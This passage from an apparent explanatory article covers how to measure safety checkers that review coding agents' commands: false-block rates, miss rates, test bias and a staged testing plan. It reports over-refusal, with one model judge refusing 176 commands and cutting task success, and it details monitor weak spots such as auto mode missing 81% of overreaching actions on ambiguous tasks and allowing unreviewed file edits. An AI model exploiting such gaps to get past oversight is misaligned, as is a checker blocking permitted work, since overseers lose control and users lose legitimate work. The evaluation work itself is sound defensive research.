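A team would need around 220 harmful cases to narrow the interval to about five points on either side. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the team would have to search about 220,000 real requests to find that many.

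CARE's false-block rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only three wrongly blocked commands. Its 95% interval is about 0.3% to 2.6%. With that range in the calculation above, between 3 and 20 of every 100 alarms would be true.

A perfect score on a small test can also be misleading. ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripted attacks in its main security test, but a checker that misses 22% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of blocking all 12.

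More tests don't always provide more evidence, because if a checker writes one policy for a task, a mistake in that policy can affect every test of the task. Sharma and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals from the 97 tasks instead of the 10,471 tests. The intervals for the four checkers other than auto mode overlap, so their order in the table is uncertain. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with identical input, the checkers gave the same answer in only 91% to 98% of cases, so a team should run a model-based checker several times.

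### False blocks over a long session

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 harmless reviewed calls has two expected false blocks. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This assumes that the blocks are independent, but they probably cluster, since a project that uses an unfamiliar program may trigger the same mistake repeatedly.

Liu and colleagues measured how the checkers affected everyday tasks. The model judge they compared with CARE refused 44 commands when the agent had one attempt at each task, and 176 when it had up to five turns. With up to five turns, the agent solved 57.67% of the tasks under the model judge and 65.33% without a checker. CARE refused four commands, and the agent solved as many tasks with it as without a checker.

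### What else distorts results

The choice of test cases can affect the results more than the checker does. Soon after auto mode's release, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it independently on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. The user's goal was clear, but the instructions left open the target, the possible damage or the level of risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, compared with 17% in Anthropic's test. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different kind of work.

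Their result also depends on which actions they count. Of the 253 actions they examined, 36.8% were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Among the 160 actions it did review, auto mode allowed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. A team should measure both the reviewer and the whole system, because users are exposed to every action the system allows, reviewed or not.

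Synthetic attacks are often necessary. Trębacz and colleagues used them because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous cases. But an invented attack may be more obvious, or more malicious, than anything the agent would do in practice. When Apollo Research retested auto mode, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across shared and held-out attacks, but Anthropic warns that this result isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

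A model may also be lenient towards commands it wrote, as CARE's reviewer may have been in the test on harmful tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore included safety models from three other companies and checkers that used no model. IBM's Granite Guardian let the least harm through (26.33%), but it denied 71.83% of the commands and had high false-block rates elsewhere.

Rules can fit a test too closely if the people who wrote them had seen it. Liu and colleagues divided the commands from GTFOBins by program, so that no program in the test had appeared in the part they used to write rules. *AgentCap* (2026), which presents an authorisation system for agents, froze its policies before the test runs but based them on the benchmark's own task descriptions, so its results may be better than they would be for unfamiliar tasks. The effect can be large, as in ActGov's tests, where the agent completed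 far fewer AgentDojo tasks with rules written for another benchmark.

Most of the published figures also come from the people who built the checker. They choose the cases, the settings and which results to publish, and even an honest developer may overlook a weakness in both the checker and the test. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, asked for more independent confirmation in response to the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned.

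### An order of tests for a team

Unit tests of the parser are a good place to start. They compare its output for a fixed request with the correct action record. `find` with `-print` and `find` with `-delete` should produce different records, while two ways of quoting the same path should produce the same record. Codex has a simple version of this for its command rules. According to OpenAI, a rule can include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the rule. Users can also test a rule file against any command without running the command.

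*QuoteBench* (2026) points out that the effect of a shell command depends on the exact characters that reach the shell, even when the typed call containing it is valid. The unit tests should therefore use the text the shell will receive, after other software has added or removed quotation marks.

The next test is to replay logged requests through the checker without running them. The log must include the facts at the time of each request, such as link destinations and file counts, because these may have changed since. After a change to the checker, people only need to read the requests whose decisions have changed. A replay can't show how the agent would have reacted to a new refusal.

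The next step is to have the checker record its decisions on live requests without enforcing them, while the existing safeguards stay in place. This trial measures delays, missing facts and false blocks in the team's own work. If the checker would have wrongly blocked 20 of 5,000 harmless requests, the 95% interval for its false-block rate would be about 0.26% to 0.62%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a trial of this size would include only about five harmful requests, too few to estimate the checker's miss rate well.

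Once the checker enforces its decisions, people should review its refusals and a sample of its approvals. Trębacz and colleagues also monitor how often users override OpenAI's reviewer, how much delay it adds and which commands it often flags. Overrides are worth reviewing, but the user may have been wrong to override the reviewer.

Misses appear only among approvals, and they are rare. With CARE's rates and one harmful request in 1,000, about one approval in 4,100 would be a miss, so a random sample of 500 approvals would have only an 11% chance of including one. The sample should therefore include a larger share of deletions, payments, messages to outsiders, and requests with an unknown target or scope.

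When reviewers find a mistake, they should label the failed field and add the case to the unit tests. The team also needs a separate set of cases that nobody uses to improve the checker, because cases already used to correct it can't be used to measure how it handles new ones.
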